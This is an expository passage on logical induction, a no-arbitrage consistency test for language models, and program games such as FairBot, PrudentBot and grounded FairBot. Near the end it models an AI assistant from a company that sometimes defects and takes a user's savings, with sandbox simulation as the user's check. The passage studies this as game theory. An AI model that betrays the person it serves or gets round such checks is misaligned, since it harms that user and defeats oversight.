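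Good calibration isn't enough, because a forecaster could achieve it by giving 80% to some claims she knows are true, to make up for others where 80% is too high. Any fast rule that separated these two kinds of claim would reveal the bias. For an inductor, a stronger version of the theorem implies that the average bias on the claims such a rule selects must keep returning to near zero, and if it converges, it converges to zero.

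### Programs that may never halt

Three theorems apply these ideas to halting. In each, a fast program generates a list of programs and inputs, though the listed programs may take any amount of time to run.

If every program on the list halts on its input, then

Pₙ("program n halts") → 1.

If the axioms prove of each program that it never halts, then

Pₙ("program n halts") → 0.

If none of the programs halts, whether or not the axioms can prove it, then for every computable function f,

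Pₙ("program n halts within f(n) steps") → 0.

All three follow from provability induction. A run that halts is a proof that the program halts, and running a program for f(n) steps would refute a false claim that it halts within that time.

The last theorem covers a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the search never ends, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't prove this. An inductor working from them still learns, by day n, not to expect a contradiction within Ack(n,n) steps. It doesn't become certain that the search never ends, because if its price for "the search halts" approached zero, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. The trader would spend less than $1 in total, yet there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares paid out,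 so its possible winnings would have no limit.

None of this contradicts Turing's theorem. A halting test must give a verdict that its user can recognise as final, whereas an inductor's price of 99% may still fall the next day. The theorems about prices approaching 1 and 0 also cover only lists on which every program halts, or on which the axioms prove that none does. A list of all programs contains both kinds, and no fast rule can separate them.

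Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can compute how long it takes for an inductor's price to become reliable. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Then, to find out whether a given program halts, we could search for a proof that it halts while checking whether the price of "it halts" is ever too low after a deadline. If the program halts, we will find the proof. If it doesn't, and the axioms prove no false halting claims, that price has a limit below $1, so we will eventually find it too low after a deadline. We could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing's theorem rules out.

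### Forecasting its own forecasts

An inductor is itself a program, so the formal language contains sentences about its prices. On day n, the inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that the price of φₙ that day lies between two bounds if the price is well inside them, and a probability near 0 if it is well outside them. Sentences that are true only if their own price is low need separate treatment.

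It also learns not to expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If f(n) is some later day, then

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(price of φₙ on day f(n)) → 0,

where Eₙ is the inductor's average forecast on day n. An inductor that thinks a claim's later price is equally likely to be 90 or 30 cents should therefore price the claim at about 60 cents now.

Suppose instead that the inductor priced the claim at 60 cents but expected its price on day f(n) to be 80 cents. A trader could buy a share in the claim for 60 cents and sell, for 80 cents, a contract that pays the claim's price on day f(n). (Shares in sentences like "the later price is above 0.1" and "the later price is above 0.2" can make up such a contract.) On that day, the trader would sell the share and pay the proceeds to the contract's buyer. The trader would make 20 cents whatever the later price was, and could repeat the trade whenever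 the inductor repeated the mistake.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a further property *self-trust*. Roughly,

Eₙ(φₙ, given that its price on day f(n) is above p) ≥ p,

again with an error that shrinks as n grows. An inductor may now think a claim unlikely. But if it supposes that it will later give the claim more than 95%, then on that supposition it already gives the claim at least about 95%. It treats its later opinion as better informed. This seems reasonable, since by then it will have seen more theorems and had more time to compute. The trust is in what the algorithm will compute from the theorems, so it doesn't extend to a future in which someone has tampered with the prices.

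### Observations as well as theorems

The onlooker couldn't learn from the sealed box without working out what each candidate program would print. A logical inductor could avoid this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the deductive process could publish observations, such as webcam readings, along with theorems. The inductor could then price "the box contains program 3" and "program 3 prints *odd*" at the same time, and traders could profit whenever the two prices were inconsistent.

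One can also add an assumption ψ to an inductor by using the ratio P(φ and ψ)/P(ψ), capped at 1, as the new price of φ. If ψ is consistent with the axioms, the result is a logical inductor for the axioms together with ψ. The cap is needed because early prices can put "φ and ψ" above ψ itself. On day 17, for example, "φ and ψ" might be priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, giving a ratio of 12. Garrabrant and colleagues leave combining observations with theorems to later work, so the onlooker doesn't yet have a theorem about how soon she would identify the right program.

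### What the guarantees leave out

The logical induction criterion does not limit how bad an inductor's forecast for prg(7) may be on any particular day before the answer is known, so it gives no guarantee to an agent that has one decision to make about one program. If someone sets all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The same is true if someone replaces the prices on the first googol days with any others.

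Even if nobody ruins the prices on purpose, the way the actual algorithm admits traders gives little reason to expect sensible prices soon. If its list runs through programs roughly in order of length, a trader that needs a 100-bit program could be around number 10³⁰. It would then have no effect on prices for the first 10³⁰ days, and would start with a weight of 2 to the power −10³⁰. Other traders might pick up the same pattern sooner, but no theorem guarantees it. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how an inductor's running time relates to its speed of learning.

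The algorithm is also extremely slow. To enforce the budgets, it checks every assignment of true or false to the traded sentences that is consistent with the published theorems. For 100 unrelated sentences, there are about 10³⁰ such assignments. Admitting only traders that run in, say, linear time reduces the work, but the inductor then learns fewer patterns.

An agent also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so logical induction doesn't answer Savage's request for a theory of when more thinking is worth the effort. It also offers little help with suppositions that turn out to be contradictory. An agent choosing between two actions may want to know what would follow if its own program printed each of two outputs, although one of them is logically impossible. The inductor's conditional probabilities may well be reasonable before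 a proof rules out that output, but no theorem guarantees this.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis. No program can carry out that method, but practical systems also combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. A practical system in the spirit of logical induction might use a small collection of simple traders in a narrow subject and find approximate prices by standard numerical methods. In 2016 they wrote that nobody had yet tried this experiment.

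*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related betting test to language models and proposes it as a training objective. It takes a finite set of statements whose logical relations are known, and uses the model's probability of answering "yes" to each one as a price q. A portfolio x says how many shares of each statement to buy, or to sell if the number is negative, and the total number bought and sold may not exceed 1. The model's *exploitability* is the largest profit that some portfolio makes in every consistent world,

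max over x of (min over worlds w of Σ x(φ)(w(φ) − q(φ))),

where w(φ) is 1 if φ is true in w and 0 otherwise. For two incompatible outputs priced at 70 cents each, the best portfolio sells half a share of each. It receives 70 cents and owes at most 50, so the exploitability is 0.2. Prices must also stay the same when someone asks the question in other words or another language.

Unlike the logical induction criterion, this test gives a number for a particular model at a particular time. But it detects only inconsistency, so a model that gave 99% to the wrong output of prg(7) and 1% to the right one would have an exploitability of zero on that pair. Logical inductors must do better in the long run, because traders can also profit from confident forecasts that keep turning out false.

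Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction when one program interacts with another whose code it can read. A program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate learns nothing definite if it runs out of time, whereas a logical inductor would assign a probability to cooperation before any proof is found. The theorems about logical induction support this approach best when an agent meets a long series of opponents, generated by some fast rule, and sees how earlier encounters turned out. They don't guarantee an accurate probability for a single encounter with an unfamiliar opponent, though a proof would still settle the question.

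## Predicting another agent by proving things about its code

A proof about an opponent's program can settle what the opponent will do in a single encounter, even if nobody has met that program before. Researchers study this kind of prediction in *program games*. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and each then outputs an action. The actions earn payoffs under the rules of an ordinary game, most often the prisoner's dilemma:

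| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives Row's payoff first. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. Two players who can't influence each other will therefore both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both cooperated. In the program game, players can influence each other's actions through their choice of program, because each program reads the other.

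### Recognising a copy

An agent can most easily predict an opponent that is a copy of itself. A program can contain its own text, compare it with the opponent's, and cooperate only if the two are identical. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

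If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switches earns at most 1, and neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it can be one here because the programs can read each other's code.

The arrangement is fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment added to one copy. The machine ignores comments, but the texts now differ, so both programs defect. The players could give their programs a list of approved texts, but then they would have to do all their thinking about opponents in advance, and the programs would still defect against any text not on the list.

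### FairBot

A better program would respond to what the opponent does, however its author wrote it. It could try to find out by running the opponent on its own code. But if both programs do this, neither ever acts, as with the two shops that ran each other's pricing software. (Programs that sometimes cooperate at random without simulating can escape the loop.)

FairBot instead searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If such a proof exists, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*. They first let FairBot search proofs of every length because the logic is simpler without a limit, although no real program can complete such a search.

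FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed using a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is not obvious, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Mutual defection therefore looks as consistent as mutual cooperation, and a proof of cooperation seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs.

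Write □X for the claim, expressed in the language of arithmetic, that PA has a proof of X. Löb's theorem is:

if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □X → X ("if X has a proof in PA, then X is true") only when it also proves X. This makes the theorem's premise stronger than it may look, since we'd expect PA to prove □X → X for every X. If X is the contradiction 0 = 1, for example, then □X → X amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

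Now let A be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the claim that the second cooperates with the first. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A, and □A → B, because this is how the two programs work.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both claims yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
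5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each program's search succeeds and both cooperate. The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because a FairBot searches only for a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects if it finds none.

All the difficulty is now inside Löb's theorem, whose own proof avoids the endless regress through self-reference. It uses three facts about PA. If PA proves X, it also proves □X. PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). And PA proves □X → □□X, meaning that if X has a proof, then PA can prove that it has one. We construct a sentence Ψ that is provably equivalent to □Ψ → X, or roughly "if this sentence has a proof, then X". Assuming that PA proves □X → X, it also proves:

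1. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → X), because Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → X.
2. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □X), from line 1 and the second fact.
3. □Ψ → □X, because the third fact supplies □□Ψ.
4. □Ψ → X, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. Ψ, because line 4 is equivalent to it.
6. □Ψ, from line 5 and the first fact.
7. X, from lines 4 and 6.

With mutual cooperation as X, a single sentence about its own provability replaces the endless tower of proofs about proofs.

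FairBot is much less fragile than CliqueBot. It cooperates with a FairBot written in another programming language, and even with one that searches for proofs in a different formal system, as long as the two systems share enough arithmetic for the argument above to work.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They compare it to a prisoner's dilemma between a person with a cold and the virus. The virus could defect by mutating into something worse, but it almost certainly won't, so it can be treated as always cooperating. The person would cooperate by going out and infecting friends, which nobody would do just because the virus hasn't mutated.

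Their PrudentBot makes two searches. It cooperates if it finds both a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that defects against everyone. It gets these results:

| Opponent | PrudentBot | Opponent's action | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
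| CooperateBot | defects | cooperates | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot passes because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it. But PA alone can't prove that FairBot passes, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency. For the test, PrudentBot therefore searches for proofs in a stronger system, PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. Once an opponent has passed, PrudentBot treats it as FairBot would, and the argument from Löb's theorem applies again.

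No program can get these results by considering only what PA proves about the opponent's action towards it. Suppose PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The program has the same information about both opponents, so it must act the same way towards both. To tell them apart, it has to consider how they act towards another program.

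No program can be the best against every opponent, including PrudentBot. For any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Limiting the length of proofs

A real program can't search forever, so FairBot(k) searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what it does against itself. After five minutes' discussion, about 95% guessed that it would find no proof and defect.

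In fact two copies cooperate once k is large enough. This follows from Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let X(k) be a claim about the number k, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most k characters". Suppose the formal system proves that

□ₖX(k) → X(k) for every k above some number.

Then there is a threshold, possibly much larger, above which X(k) always has a proof of at most k characters. Let X(k) be the claim that FairBot(k) cooperates with itself. If a proof of X(k) fits within the limit, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds.

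A short enough proof exists because one general argument covers all values of k, and applying it to a particular k requires little more than writing that number down, which takes about log₂k binary digits. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit and fits once k is large enough. Critch's theorem doesn't give a usable figure for how large k must be. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting by recording the smallest k at which two particular programs cooperate, using a weak formal system.

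### Why the trusting program defects

Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it would find the proof and defect.

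For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, even though CUPOD(k) seems friendlier than FairBot(k). CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so if the formal system proves only truths, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Two copies defect for the same reason that FairBots cooperate. Let X(k) be the claim that CUPOD(k) defects against itself. If X(k) has a proof within the limit, the program finds it and defects, which makes X(k) true. The bounded theorem then implies that X(k) has such a proof for large k, so both copies find it and defect.

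In each pair, the programs take the action that requires a proof instead of their default. Critch and colleagues suggest that, similarly, two organisations that cooperate mainly because they know little about each other might stop cooperating once each can read the other's rules. This is only an analogy, since organisations don't search all proofs up to a given length.

### Match-ups that resisted proof

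When FairBot(k) meets CUPOD(k), neither program's prediction is self-fulfilling, so the bounded theorem doesn't help. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for a formal system they designed.

The proof system adds two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1, without fixing which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in FairBot(k) also turns it into CUPOD(k). FairBot(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that FairBot(k) defects, so by this symmetry either both proofs exist within the length limit or neither does. If both existed, FairBot(k) would cooperate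 with a defector, which it never does. So both searches fail, and FairBot(k) defects while CUPOD(k) cooperates. FairBot(k) earns 3 and CUPOD(k) earns 0.

Critch and colleagues considered an argument from symmetry, but saw that it fails if the proof checker treats the two actions differently. Duclaux and colleagues removed that obstacle by designing the system to be symmetric. Their proof doesn't cover a system that simply encodes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1.

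Other match-ups depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. When a search up to length k fails, proving the consequences may take more than k characters. An inverter, for example, searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects, and cooperates only if it finds one. Any such proof would be wrong, because finding it would make the inverter cooperate. So no such proof exists and the inverter defects, but proving this takes more than k characters.

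How many more is an open question. Let Con(n) be the claim that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Any proof of Con(n) must be at least some fixed power of n symbols long, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself. They settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on questions at least as hard as this one.

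One of the nine matches CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Critch and colleagues had shown only that CUPOD(k) can't defect while CIMCIC(k) cooperates. The other three outcomes remain possible, and Duclaux and colleagues showed which facts about proof length would lead to each.

A version of PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both searches cooperates with itself and with FairBot(k) only if the proofs of failure fit within that limit. Otherwise, both sides defect. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to carry over to limited searches "with the right parameters". PrudentBot may need a much larger limit for the test against DefectBot, but Duclaux and colleagues analyse only the version with a single limit.

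Even experts misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues included an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Their answer was that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone when k, the limit on proof length, is large. If the program finds the proof, it defects. The "if" part is then false, which makes the whole statement true whatever the opponent does. Finding the proof therefore makes the statement true, which is one way that proofs about an agent's own action can mislead it.

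Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check all their proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but the checker accepts only valid steps, so a sceptical reader can concentrate on the ten definitions the results depend on.

### The cost of searching

Critch and colleagues define the proof search as a brute-force one that tries every text in alphabetical order. With 50 symbols, there are already about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies programs that simulate each other, has argued that simulation takes far less computation.

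Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to their theorems. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two such programs using existing proof-search software.

This works well against opponents whose cooperation has a familiar proof. It helps less when no proof exists, because the program must then try every candidate proof or stop early. Stopping early and defecting is safe, but the program may lose a willing partner. The partner must also be able to prove that the search won't stop too soon. Duclaux and colleagues call the full search impractical and derive the outcomes by reasoning about the programs without running them.

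Shorter arguments would also help. Critch and colleagues asked whether one could prove Löb's theorem without the self-referential sentence Ψ. *Payor's lemma*, named after James Payor, doesn't do that, but it gives cooperation by a simpler route if we change the programs slightly. Let E be the claim that both programs cooperate. Each program now cooperates if it finds a proof of □E → E, that is, of "if mutual cooperation has a proof, it happens". PA can then prove:

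1. E → (□E → E), by ordinary logic.
2. □E → □(□E → E), from line 1.
3. □E → E, from line 2, because both programs cooperate if □(□E → E).
4. □(□E → E), because PA has just proved line 3.
5. E, from line 4, again because of how the programs work.

The argument needs neither Ψ nor the fact that □X → □□X. Establishing that fact takes a lot of work when proofs have limited length. Duclaux and colleagues devoted about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines to a version of it. The same five-line argument works for a group of any size if E is the claim that all its members cooperate.

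With no limit on proofs, these programs are as safe as FairBot, though showing this takes Löb's theorem. If one of them finds a proof of □E → E, then PA also proves E, so the opponent cooperates. Limited searches are riskier. Against DefectBot, "if mutual cooperation has a short proof, it happens" is true because no such proof exists. A program that proved this statement would cooperate with a defector. Whether it can do so within its limit again depends on whether it can prove that a search fails, so even the simpler argument requires checking the limits carefully.

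### Dependence on how programs are written

Without a limit on proof length, FairBot's response doesn't depend on its opponent's coding style. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot and PrudentBot treat two opponents alike whenever PA can prove that the opponents always act alike. In this sense, both bots improve on CliqueBot.

Limiting the length of proofs makes the way a program is written matter again. If a program's code is too tangled for a proof to fit within the limit, FairBot(k) defects against it, even if it would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards people for writing programs that others can verify. That seems right when people can choose how to write their programs. It does little to help someone whose program is complicated for good reasons, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between their small programs and large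 neural networks.

The results also depend on which other programs are playing. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mixture, reached full cooperation, and FairBot(k) survived in every one. They then added two hostile programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except FairBot(k). The share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%, and some of the rest were still defecting when the simulation ended. These simulations assume that the proofs of failure in the unsettled match-ups don't fit within the limit. When the proofs were assumed to fit, 95.9% of the populations without the hostile programs reached full cooperation.

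### No proof, no opinion

A failed proof search doesn't tell FairBot(k) how likely its opponent is to cooperate. Suppose an opponent tries a trillion trillion inputs to the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 and defects only if one of them gives 256 zeros. If we treat the outputs as random, the chance that it defects is about 1 in 10⁵³. But proving that it cooperates would presumably require checking every one of those inputs, so unless k were enormous, FairBot(k) would defect, just as it does against DefectBot.

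Critch and colleagues show that proof search can handle opponents that toss coins. Their probabilistic program searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When q is at least one half and the search limit is large, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their coin tosses are known to be independent. With q = 0.9, that is 80% or 81%. These probabilities come from the coin tosses, so they don't help predict the SHA-256 opponent, whose action is fixed. An estimate for that opponent has to come from a heuristic argument or a method such as logical induction, and neither guarantees that the program will avoid exploitation.

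Duclaux and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know which program it faces. The agent assigns each candidate program a probability and searches for a proof that the program would cooperate. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it has proved would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold. This method combines empirical uncertainty about the opponent's code with proofs about what each possible program would do. However, the agent loses FairBot's safety, because the real opponent may be one of the candidates for which it found no proof.

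They tested such agents with the same eight programs and varied how much a signal reduced uncertainty about the opponent's identity. In one series with an 80% threshold, mutual defection was the only equilibrium when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Agents that required certainty cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent exactly.

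## Predicting another agent by simulating it

A program that can't prove anything about its opponent may still be able to run it and copy its move. If only one player submits such a program, the other can only choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and will prefer to cooperate. If both players submit one, the programs keep running each other and never choose a move.

### Grounded FairBot

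*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the loop by randomizing. Its *grounded FairBot* immediately cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with grounded FairBot's source code as input and copies the result.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and two copies meet. One time in ten, the first copy cooperates at once. Otherwise it starts a run of the second copy, which either cooperates at once or starts a new run of the first, and so on. Each run has a 10% chance of being the last, so the average number of runs is 1/ε = 10, counting the first. The chance that a chain lasts more than 100 runs is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and the chance that it never ends is zero.

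The two copies always cooperate, even though each cooperates outright only a tenth of the time. A chain of simulations can end only when some run cooperates outright. The run that started that one then copies its cooperation, and so does each earlier run, back to the first.

DefectBot gets cooperation from grounded FairBot one time in ten. With the payoffs used above for the prisoner's dilemma, it earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, and grounded FairBot earns 0.9. DefectBot's owner would have done better to submit a program that cooperates, which earns 2. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability p gets cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and so earns

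1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

on average. This rises with p as long as ε is below one half, so two grounded FairBots are then in equilibrium. The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, makes mutual cooperation worth 3 points and unilateral defection worth 4, which raises it to two thirds.

A smaller ε means less cooperation with defectors but longer chains. At ε = 0.01, grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only one time in a hundred, but two copies of it need 100 runs on average. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) finds this back-and-forth wasteful. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the runs. Every chain between two grounded FairBots ends in cooperation, so the compiler could output "cooperate" immediately.

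The program resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating without simulating corresponds to the first round, and simulating the opponent corresponds to checking its last move. The same method can turn any strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program, including strategies for other two-player games. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that the resulting program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy.

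### How it fares against other programs

Grounded FairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, though grounded FairBot simulates its opponent and FairBot searches for proofs. If FairBot cooperates, grounded FairBot does too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that if grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, then grounded FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic also proves that grounded FairBot cooperates, so the proof FairBot searches for exists.

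PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but grounded FairBot does so only 90% of the time. Oesterheld therefore modifies PrudentBot slightly, so that it requires a proof only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. If that probability is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and grounded FairBot cooperate. CliqueBot still defects, because it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own.

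Like FairBot, grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Oesterheld tells Filan that this may not be a mistake. A cunning opponent could choose its program at random from a sequence that starts with CooperateBot, in which each later program cooperates only with those that cooperate with the one before it. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot then loses the cooperation of the second program. A CooperateBot from an expert might therefore be bait, but one from a beginner is probably a poor program. Oesterheld guesses that about 30% of tournament entries do nothing useful, and in a tournament he would mostly try to exploit them.

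### More than two players

With three players, a program might run both of the others nine times in ten. Each run would then start 1.8 new runs on average, and each of those 1.8 more. Let h be the chance that the process ever ends. It ends if the program acts at once or if both of the runs it starts come to an end, so

h = 0.1 + 0.9h².

The solutions are 1 and 1/9. The smaller one is correct, because the chance of finishing within a given number of levels starts at 0.1 and never rises above 1/9. The program would therefore run forever with probability 8/9.

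A program could instead simulate one opponent, chosen at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that this is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each player either gives everyone a point or keeps two points. If each program copies the action it sees in its simulation, one player's defection makes the others defect more often, and cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to one third. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

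In another of their games, it does matter who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other, or do nothing. If player 1's program runs player 2's program and finds that it defects, player 2 may have defected first. But player 2's program may instead be punishing player 3 for a defection it found in its own simulation. Cooper and colleagues show that player 2 or player 3 gains by defecting, whichever rule player 1 uses to decide whom to punish.

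Their solution uses shared random numbers to set how deep the simulation goes. All the programs receive the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is 0, the program acts without simulating anything. If the count is 3, it runs every player's program three times, cutting off enough of the start of the list to make the count 0, then 1, then 2. It then chooses its action as if the results were the history of three earlier rounds. The count falls at every level of simulation, so the process must end. Many of the runs are duplicates, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite if the programs repeat them all. Storing and reusing results makes the expected running time finite, and it then grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε.

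### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Cooper and colleagues prove that if these programs share random numbers, they can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold her down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 1 point by defecting, so the programs can sustain any attainable payoffs in which both players average more than 1. Some of these are unfair. For example, one program may always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, so that they average 1.2 and 2.4 points respectively.

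If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these outcomes are lost. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Instead of cooperating, a pirate can pay towards a lawyer or grab 14 pieces, which leaves nothing for those who cooperate. If two pay, the lawyer enforces a split that leaves everyone with 9.

Suppose pirate 1's program grabs with probability 3/4, and when another program simulates it, all the simulated rounds show the same choice. The simulations show a grab three quarters of the time, but they run on the other programs' own random numbers, so their results are independent of what pirate 1 does. The other programs sometimes punish her when she has cooperated and sometimes miss a grab. Whether they punish by grabbing or by hiring lawyers, she averages more than 10.6 pieces, so she gains by deviating.

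Without shared random numbers, no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating. Programs that compare texts can, because if one pirate submitted an unfamiliar text, the other two programs could both hire lawyers and limit her to 9.

The difficulty disappears in games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma above is one, since cooperating always gives the other player 2 points and reduces the cooperator's own payoff by 1. In such games, programs can sustain cooperation with independent random numbers.

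It can also help to run the opponent twice. In a two-player game from the same paper, player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. Money she sends doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's once and sends the money if the result is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, it receives the money with probability 1 − q and averages

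(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

dollars. At q = 1/4 this is $2.25, which beats the $2 from always being fair. If player 1's program demands a fair result in two independent runs, the average becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. Both runs end because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anyone.

### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games where only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In its main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice declines, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she declines because Bobble would gain more if the AI defected.

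Now suppose that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. In one equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Blind trust costs her an average of $7,000 (7% of $100,000), the same as a simulation, so she has no reason to prefer either. Bobble gets $25,000 if its AI cooperates and averages the same if it defects, since defection earns $150,000 but works only the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

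If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But Bobble defects less often, only 1% of the time when a simulation costs $1,000. At prices above $20,000, this equilibrium no longer exists. Even at $7,000, the players can remain stuck in distrust. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, simulations will show it cooperating too rarely to be worth the price, and Alice walks away as before.

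Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other, letting the first simulate the second creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided simulation takes few enough resources. More precisely, the result applies to games where both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance.

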